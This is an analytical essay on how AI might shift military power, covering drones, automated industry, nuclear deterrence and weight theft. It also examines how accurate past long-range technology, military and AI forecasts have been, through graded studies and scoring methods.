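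Drones in Ukraine show more clearly what autonomy adds. Most small attack drones have a human pilot, and jamming often cuts the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. With AI guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that AI guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of drones would make five times as many successful attacks.

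That is a large gain from a fairly simple kind of AI, but it doesn't mean an army with such drones becomes five times as strong. Both armies also got round jamming without AI, by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables. Defenders hung nets over roads and used other drones as interceptors. Neither side achieved a decisive breakthrough with its drones in 2024 or 2025.

### Advantage through output

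A country could also gain an advantage by making far more weapons than its rivals. If automated industry doubles its output every year, even a short head start could matter a great deal. Suppose two countries begin with equal industries, and one automates first:

> ratio of output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

With a lead of two years and a doubling time of one year, the leader makes four times as much as its rival. If the rival then automates and grows just as fast, the ratio stays at four. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

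| Doubling time | One-year lead | Two-year lead | Five-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The last row may be the most realistic for the first few years, at least for heavy industry. In Binder's model of the American economy, described earlier, the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years. At that rate, a country with a two-year lead would have about 40% more electricity than its rival, rather than four times as much.

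Countries also start with industries of different sizes. China's manufacturing output is roughly 1.7 times that of the United States. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give the United States about 2.4 times China's output, but it would give China nearly seven times America's.

Existing weapons reduce the leader's advantage further. Suppose two countries produce weapons at the same rate, and each starts with an arsenal equal to ten years of production. The leader then automates, making weapons at twice the old rate in the first year and four times the old rate in the second, while its rival's output stays the same. The leader's output has quadrupled, but its arsenal is only a third larger than its rival's (16 years of old production against 12). If the rival then automates too, and both countries double their output each year, the leader's arsenal will be 2.2 times as large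 as its rival's after two more years (40 against 18).

The rival could also spend more of its output on weapons. A country that devotes 20% of its production to its armed forces can match a country that devotes 5% but has four times the industry. If the rival kept this up, it would grow more slowly and fall further behind, because machines that make missiles aren't making more machines.

History partly supports the output argument. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 160,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built fewer than 70,000. That superiority helped the Allies to win, although the war went on until the following summer. In Vietnam the United States had a far larger economy than its opponent and still lost, because its enemy was willing to bear losses for longer. Dear also expects most future wars to drag on, with insurgents continuing to fight after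 their country has fallen.

### What can cancel a lead

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that either kind of advantage would let one great power conquer another. A country that is losing badly can still retaliate. If it has 400 warheads and its enemy can destroy or intercept 99% of them, four would still get through, on average, and could destroy four cities. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 400, the enemy would need about a 99.97% chance of stopping each one, assuming the attempts are independent.

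Both Dear and the UK Ministry of Defence expect nuclear deterrence to last. Dear argues that even a superintelligent AI could not persuade every leader to give up the option of retaliating out of spite. That is a judgement about human behaviour, and he doesn't rule out better ways of intercepting missiles or disabling arsenals. The ministry expects new sensors to make the seas more transparent, which could expose the submarines that carry many countries' most secure warheads. It also expects nuclear powers to expand and diversify their arsenals, and adding warheads is probably easier than building a nearly perfect defence.

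A very large lead in output might change this. A country with 32 times its rival's industry could fill the oceans with sensors and build interceptors by the million. Its rival might see this coming and try to sabotage the data centres or factories first, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Deterrence also gives much less protection to countries without nuclear weapons, and it may not stop a powerful country from taking control of satellites or trade routes. Forecasters should therefore name the rival and state what the leader will be able to force it to do.

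Slow procurement is a more ordinary obstacle. Kott (2019) writes in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that a major American programme commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Work on the F-35 fighter, a typical case, began in 1993, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015. At that pace, a weapon conceived in 2030 would enter service around 2050. The Space Force plans on a similar timescale, with a new generation of navigation satellites due in 2040, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

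Wartime governments can buy simple weapons much faster. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. AI guidance also spreads quickly because it is mostly software. The two-decade delay is therefore a good reason to doubt early dates for new bombers or warships, but not for better drones. AI might shorten the large programmes too, though much of the delay comes from testing and government budgets, which better designs alone won't fix. Saltzman told the industry that meeting the threats of the next 15 years would require a "generational shift" in how the Space Force buys its systems.

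Opponents will look for countermeasures. The UK Ministry of Defence expects large numbers of cheap, often commercial weapons to counter some of the most advanced ones. Dear expects attackers and defenders to have to improve ever faster just to keep pace with each other, and puts a 90% probability on a reliable knock-out blow remaining out of reach. But he assumes that both sides have superintelligence. If only one side has it, he thinks that side is almost certain to win. The military balance therefore depends heavily on how long a country can keep superintelligence to itself.

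A country's lead in AI might not last long, because a trained model is a set of files that a spy or hacker can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to steal one. Suppose a country has a two-year lead, but its rival steals the model after six months and starts automating immediately. If output doubles every year, the leader's advantage in output falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold.

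That example assumes the thief already has enough chips to run the model and enough factories to use it. A country without them would gain better planning and software from the theft, but not many more weapons. Theft therefore threatens a lead in decision-making more than a lead in production. A country that had already built the robots and factories would keep them even if every other country had its AI.

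### Grading the forecasts of the 1990s

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) tested how well people had predicted the weapons of 2020. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 and chose five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of an Army study group and a novel by an intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, including a prediction that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground.

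The study left out vague statements, purely naval or air technologies, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a forecast that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress became a plain statement that it would be. The study therefore can't show whether the forecasters were appropriately unsure.

Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each statement received at least four grades. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade and gave special weight to the people who knew the field best. A technology counted as fully available if any advanced country had a tested prototype, a company offered it for sale, or anyone was using it even experimentally, whether or not any army owned it in useful numbers.

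The score depends on the definition of success:

| Definition | Score |
|---|---|
| Average grade across all statements | 76% |
| Share of statements graded at least half true | 81% |
| Share graded more than half true | 73% |
| Share that pointed to a promising direction for research | 89% |

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for NATO, gives the accuracy as "76% or better". Counts in Kott and Perconti's original study give 73%, so 76% isn't quite the minimum. The 89% figure is a very generous measure, because a weapon can remain a promising direction for decades without working.

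Forecasts about information were more accurate than forecasts about physical equipment. Accuracy averaged 87% for sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts were most accurate for sensors, at 95%, and least accurate for weapons that fire directly at a visible target, at 50%. Statistical tests suggest that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

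Some statements were also much easier than others, such as one author's prediction in the late 1990s that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. A few statements contradict each other. One author expected no electromagnetic guns on ground vehicles or aircraft, while another expected one on a flying gunship, so one of them was bound to be right. Kott and Perconti didn't compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as predicting that everything already in development would work by 2020, so it's hard to know how much skill a score of 76% represents.

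### What the gap means for AI

Richard Albright found a similar gap in forecasts from 1967. He suggested, according to Kott and Perconti, that computing was easier to predict because its costs and capabilities had followed steady trends. AI also has measurable trends, but a forecast of superintelligence extends them far beyond anything yet observed. The record therefore doesn't justify assuming that forecasts about military AI will be about 87% accurate just because AI is an information technology.

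Many forecasts about military AI also depend on physical technology. An army of robot soldiers needs software that understands its surroundings, a durable body and a lightweight power source. If we apply the old scores to these parts and treat them as independent, the chance that all three arrive is 0.87 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 37%. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a forecaster with good evidence about the software should still be cautious about the robot. The output argument depends on even more physical technology, since factories and mines have to work before the weapons appear.

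An earlier review suggests that the advantage of information technology may depend on how forecasts are graded. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, completed STAR21, a study for the Army in which most forecasts were for about 15 years ahead. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists to grade the study, and the result was a C. The forecasts were about right for around a quarter of the 104 topics, too optimistic for another quarter and wrong for roughly a quarter. Nearly a quarter of the topics were developments that the study had missed.

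The worst misses were in computing and communications, including the World Wide Web, the spread of personal computers and the wireless revolution. The forecasters also missed very small drones and the handheld satellite navigation that soldiers soon relied on. Kott and Perconti didn't count missed technologies, which they call a profound limitation of their study. Most of the information technology that people expected did arrive, but so did much that they hadn't predicted. In a forecast about military power, missing a technology may be a more serious failure than predicting one that never arrives, because an army can lose to a weapon it never considered.

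STAR21 also made a forecast about AI, that computers would recognise targets automatically. Lyons and colleagues report that by 2008 the Army could collect the necessary images but still had no good way to interpret them. Today's targeting systems can do much of this work. A grader would therefore have marked the forecast too optimistic in 2008 but would probably mark it correct in 2026.

Timing can greatly affect the score. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Shannon Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if its timing error was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A forecast made in 2025 for 2045 would succeed if the event came between 2039 and 2051. Even with that allowance, only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye's team looked at different technologies, so timing can't explain the whole difference between 14%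 and 76%. But their result still matters a lot to someone who needs to know whether a weapon will arrive by 2040 or 2050.

Long trends in performance are another possible guide. Kott combined weapons from the longbow to the modern tank and measured the energy each could direct at a target, per unit of time and of the system's own weight. This measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. At the later rate, it would double once between 2035 and 2050. If AI sped up the trend as much as the change around the Industrial Revolution did, it would double every 3.75 years and grow 16-fold over the same period. Simply extending the present trend assumes that no such break will happen, although forecasts of transformative AI predict one.

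None of these scores measures whether a technology changed who could win a war. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that some army will have a working swarm of fully autonomous drones by 2040, and a 60% chance that at least three armies will have 10,000 or more such drones. The forecaster might give only a 3% chance that these swarms will let one nuclear power defeat another without suffering nuclear retaliation. A working prototype in 2040 would earn the first forecast a good score even if the balance of power had not changed.

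## Checking the record of long-range technology forecasts

The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti graded looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Other researchers have graded forecasts about technology in general, including some from the 1960s about the year 2000. The hit rates they report run from 3% to 100%, and much of that range comes from how they chose and graded the forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

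Nobody can score a forecast fairly unless it makes a clear claim and gives a date, and the grader should be someone other than the forecaster. If the forecaster also stated a probability, the grader can calculate a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

> Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone made three forecasts in 1990 about the year 2020:

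| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the world's adults own a mobile phone | 90% | 1 | 0.01 |
| A fusion plant sells electricity | 60% | 0 | 0.36 |
| People have landed on Mars | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.14. Giving all three a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and giving them all 90% would have scored 0.54, because the scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

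Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 events, about 20 should happen. Three forecasts are far too few to test calibration. Good calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who knew that 45% of a list would come true, and gave 45% to every item, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell us which items to expect.

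Few forecasters of the 1960s gave probabilities, so most studies of them count hits. A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. For example, the software engineer Dan Luu, who has graded many futurists, notes that the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly bets against people who expect something drastic, so his method would never predict a big change until it was nearly certain.

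### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the prediction might still come true, and a 4 or 5 meant it was plainly wrong or baffling.

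Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was 2 or better. The experts gave their best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. Forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence got the worst grades.

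The averaging rule can produce odd results. If four experts gave a forecast a 1 and four gave it a 3, it passed, even though half of them thought it hadn't happened yet. If the experts who gave it a 1 had given it a 2 instead, it would have failed.

Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, so the rest of the list must have averaged below 45%. The economist John Kay noticed the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He writes that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, as the Hudson Institute did. Electronics was the one exception. Some of the missing technologies were feasible. Kay says engineers could have built automated grocery stores, but shoppers didn't want them.

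Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation on their main list "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true. He also points to their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave odds of between one in six and five in six. Each innovation on the main list should therefore have had a chance above five in six.

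They may have meant something weaker by "a great likelihood", perhaps only 65%, but even that would have been overconfident. With 45 hits in 100, giving every item 90% scores 0.45 and giving every item 65% scores 0.29. Giving every item 50% would have scored better than either.

### RAND's survey of automation, space and weapons

Three years before Kahn and Wiener's book, the research organisation RAND surveyed experts about automation, space, weapons, scientific breakthroughs, population and the prevention of war. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the survey, which used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The technique was meant to stop persuasive people from swaying the others.

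Six panels each answered four questionnaires, spaced about two months apart. Of roughly 150 people approached, 82 took part, and 42 of those worked at RAND or consulted for it. On average, only 14.5 people per panel answered each round.

For each innovation, Gordon and Helmer found the year by which each expert thought it had a 50% chance of happening, then took the median. For reliable weather forecasts the median was 1975, with quartiles of 1972 and 1988. Even if the panel were perfectly calibrated, about half of the innovations would arrive after their median dates, so counting every late arrival as a mistake would be unfair. The weather prediction also can't be graded as written, because the result depends on how far ahead the forecasts look. Forecasts of tomorrow's weather are now reliable by most standards, but forecasts for three weeks ahead are not.

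The forecast for another innovation shows how easily the medians could change. The experts' median date for drugs that control personality was at first 2050. Gordon and Helmer suspected that people had understood the item in different ways, so they rewrote it to specify widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs. The median then moved to 2000, but they couldn't tell how much of the shift came from the new wording, because the panel's membership had also changed.

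*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) looks back at the survey for RAND but doesn't give it an overall score. Bauman counts artificial organs, automated translation, robots that replace some workers, and oral contraception as successes, though American women could already buy oral contraceptives in 1960. The failures include control of gravity, which one expert thought could lift enemy troops off the ground. The experts expected the world's population to reach eight billion in 2100, but it did so in 2022, even though population is usually among the easier things to forecast.

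The survey did include some probabilities. The median expert gave a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and a 25% chance within 25 years. No war between the great powers had broken out by 1989, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.06. Those are good scores, but an expert who said 1% would have scored even better, and we can't tell from a single outcome which of them judged the danger correctly.

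*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers went back to the contributors to another Delphi survey from 1969. After only eight years, the forecasts looked too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the whole project.

### BryceTech's larger samples

The space consultancy BryceTech and its predecessor, the Tauri Group, have graded far more forecasts than Albright did. They began with about 300 for the US Department of Defense, work that led to a peer-reviewed article. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine characteristics of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or were shorter-term. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry,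 the article also found that experts were best at predicting what would happen, while numerical trends were best for predicting when.

A follow-up in 2012 checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that method and time horizon mattered. The company then studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and extended its work to subjects other than technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew 761 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the RAND survey, two NASA reports and *The Limits to Growth*. Researchers looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, and a senior analyst reviewed their work. They verified 435 forecasts and used 423 in the statistical tests.

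Mullins found that every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing and that trend analysis did better than expert opinion. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. No statistical model could predict which forecasts would succeed.

Mullins also found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten years. This seems to contradict the earlier article partly because the 2018 study left out the short forecasts that had done best. The definition of success also favors long forecasts, because Mullins, like Fye's team, allowed a timing error of up to 30% of the forecast period, which is three years for a 10-year forecast and nine for a 30-year one. If both succeed equally often, the typical error in years must grow with the horizon.

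The results are encouraging, but only against the low standard of uninformed guessing. Researchers couldn't verify 43% of the usable forecasts, partly for lack of information. If events that never happened leave less evidence, the true record is probably worse than the measured one. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, chose the documents partly for their rigour, so their forecasts should be better than typical ones.

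### Tetlock on politics

Military forecasts depend on politics, which may be even harder to predict than technology. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability estimates from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Luu quotes his later summary that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Tetlock sees no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from very obvious developments and occasional lucky hits.

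Tetlock and colleagues later looked for exceptions, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They used forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, covering periods of up to 25 years, about things that rarely change. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. The study therefore gives some reason to trust specialists on which states will have nuclear weapons in 2050, but much less reason to trust anyone on which states will still have their present borders.

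### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's 7%

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether past futurists did so badly that we should ignore long-range forecasts about AI. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a study he commissioned from Arb Research. It covered predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with a last column that counts the ambiguous ones as misses:

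| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. He thought Clarke's forecasts were solid and Heinlein's were poor. Overall, he calls the three mediocre but not hopeless, and he says much the same of Kahn and Wiener, whose predictions he found interesting but far too confident.

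Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher conclusion. Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu checked the list they cited and found that 4 of the 59 predictions that could be graded were correct.

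Ambiguous predictions explain little of the difference between the two assessments, since counting them as misses lowers Karnofsky's rates by only four to nine percentage points. The choice of forecasters matters more, because Kurzweil and Kaku expected rapid change almost everywhere, while some of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be fairly dull. Luu also reads claims more strictly and would have rejected many that Arb marked correct.

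Most of the predictions in Arb's sample had no clear date, so Arb assigned each of these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, purely technological and clearly dated. Arb marked 11 of those correct, 7 incorrect and 7 ambiguous.

Both writers discuss Kurzweil, and there they disagree about the same data. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the plan to dismantle Mercury, had recruited volunteers to grade 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Armstrong's report added up all the grades, and Karnofsky quotes its finding that 52% were flatly "false". Luu objects that volunteers skipped some predictions, so each prediction needs its own result before anyone counts. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, shows how much the method of combining the grades matters:

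| A prediction counts as true if | True predictions, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Its average grade is better than 1.5 (1 is "true", 5 is "false") | 3 |
| Its median grade is 1 | 6 |
| Its average grade is better than 2 | 8 |
| Its most common grade is 1 | 14 |

Between 3% and 13% of Kurzweil's predictions came true. Karnofsky doesn't dispute that most of them failed, but he calls the record "mediocre" to "fine" because the predictions were bold and some were notable hits. Luu answers that the hits were mostly safe predictions, such as that there would be no great economic collapse.

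Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything worthwhile about the distant future, and his evidence suggests that they can. Luu asks whether we should believe a particular futurist's claims as written, and usually we shouldn't. Judging a claim about 2050 that gives a number and a date is closer to Luu's question, but 7% isn't a fair starting probability for such a claim because it is based on one unusually bold forecaster.

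### How grading goes wrong

Vague language is the most common fault. Arb marked as correct a statement that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity. Luu would not grade it because nothing could prove it false. But if graders exclude every hedged statement, only the confident ones remain, which makes futurists look overconfident. Forecasters can avoid both problems by stating probabilities, which allow graders to score uncertain predictions too.

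Forecasters tend to grade their own forecasts generously. In 1997 the futurist Andy Hines and two colleagues published 107 forecasts about 2025. One was that energy use per person in rich countries would be 34% lower than in 1990. In 2009 Hines marked this forecast "on track" in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, though he admitted that it would not come true if present trends continued. By 2023 energy use per person in the United States had fallen about 17%, half the forecast amount. Hines has put the accuracy of his team's forecasts at about 67%.

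Famous forecasts are a biased sample because people forget the failures. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise. Luck can also produce a perfect record. If 1,000 people each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right.

A forecast that gets the technology right but the date wrong is hard to grade fairly. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* compares two people writing in 1960. One predicts something unlikely for 2010 and it happens in 2011, while the other predicts something for 1965 that still hasn't happened. A strict grader would mark both wrong, even though the first was impressively close. It is better to record the error in years, as BryceTech does.

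Graders also disagree about what happened. The most common grade for Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many volunteers marked it false or nearly false, probably because they had different ideas of "very effective" and "widely used". Grading with software does not remove the problem. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage had OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, find and grade predictions in an Asimov article that Arb had already graded. The model and Arb gave identical grades to 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found, partly because Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model closer to Arb.

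### What carries over to 2050

A forecast that a specific new physical technology will arrive decades from now should start at a probability below 50% if it rests on expert opinion alone. Kahn and Wiener called everything on their list very likely, but fewer than 45% of the items outside computing and communication arrived in time. Forecasts based on measured trends deserve more trust, as solar power also showed.

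Under BryceTech's rule, a forecast made in 2026 for 2050 would succeed if the event came between 2043 and 2057. Events came late about as often as early, so a technology that a good forecaster dates to 2050 has only about an even chance of arriving by then.

The social effects of machines are harder to predict than the machines themselves. In 1968 the Foreign Policy Association published a book of forecasts about 2018, and the historian Jill Lepore revisited it 50 years later. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her conclusion that most of the expected machines had been invented, but that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". Forecasters can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct trend. Dixon correctly expected the cost of phone lines to fall, but concluded that homes would have a great many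 of them by 2005. A forecaster who is confident that cheap robots will exist in 2050 should therefore be less confident about what people will do with them.

The historical record is a much weaker guide if AI changes the pace of invention. Suppose a technology needs 60 more years of work at the old pace. If AI makes all the work ten times as fast from 2035, the technology arrives around 2040. If half the work left in 2035 is building and testing that AI can't speed up, it arrives around 2063. Past forecasts that predicted too early a date because the work was slow are a poor guide to the first case but still a good guide to the second. The record also remains a good guide to technologies that people could have built but didn't want.

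Faster invention would probably also bring more surprises. Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, argue that forecasters who study each science separately miss the inventions that come from combining them. Modern biosensors, for example, needed advances in molecular biology, materials and computing. AI that is expert in every field might find such combinations more often, and a list of expected technologies made in 2026 would then miss more of what matters in 2050.

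But forecasters have predicted acceleration before. In *Future Shock* (1970) Alvin Toffler argued that technology feeds on itself, citing among his examples the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. Airliners today fly no faster than they did when he wrote. In 2001 Kurzweil said that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it was rising by only 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the increase did not speed up as Kurzweil predicted.

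Today's forecasters have better evidence than Toffler or Kurzweil had, because METR has measured a speed-up in AI progress at Anthropic and attributes most of it to AI. But forecasters should keep giving the record of past forecasts a lot of weight for reactors, rockets and robot factories until someone measures a similar speed-up in those fields.

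## Checking the record of AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. For decades, leading researchers expected human-level AI much too soon. Since about 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the Dartmouth forecast among its five case studies.

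Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who both attended the workshop, wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from it.

### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the joke that AI is always twenty years away against 95 predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

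The joke was partly true. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. There was little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

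Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest. This is limited evidence, because the sample is small and includes only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, adds that people who think AI is close are probably more likely to publish a date.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor record is more useful than their statistics. Experts do well at tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI had received that feedback. New ideas are also much harder to predict than steady work. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, because nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved.

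Some recent forecasts still fall in the suspicious range. The expert panel's central date of 2050 and the 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers were both 24 years away when they were given. Either date could still be right, but the 24-year gap is a reason to check whether the time left until a forecaster's date shrinks as the years pass.

### The error changes direction

Experts' forecasts of AI progress were fairly accurate for a while. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, AI had started writing high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the researchers' predictions with events up to that point and judged them "just right" overall.

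The first clear signs that forecasters were underestimating AI came from test scores. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a better comparison between kinds of forecaster. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions over four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

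| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on every question, giving the actual result two to four times the probability the superforecasters gave it, but they still did badly. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

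Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology because they were even more optimistic than the superforecasters. Specialists may expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast.

The typical forecaster in each group did no better than either of two simple rules: predict no change, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

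### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel, checked forecasts by several groups against events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
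| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

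Todd had been more bullish than most but still underestimated progress, and he gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains from low scores. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

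The claim in Todd's title, that almost everyone underestimated AI, is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about one coding test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and much too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. People who follow AI closely could apparently predict its test scores a year ahead.

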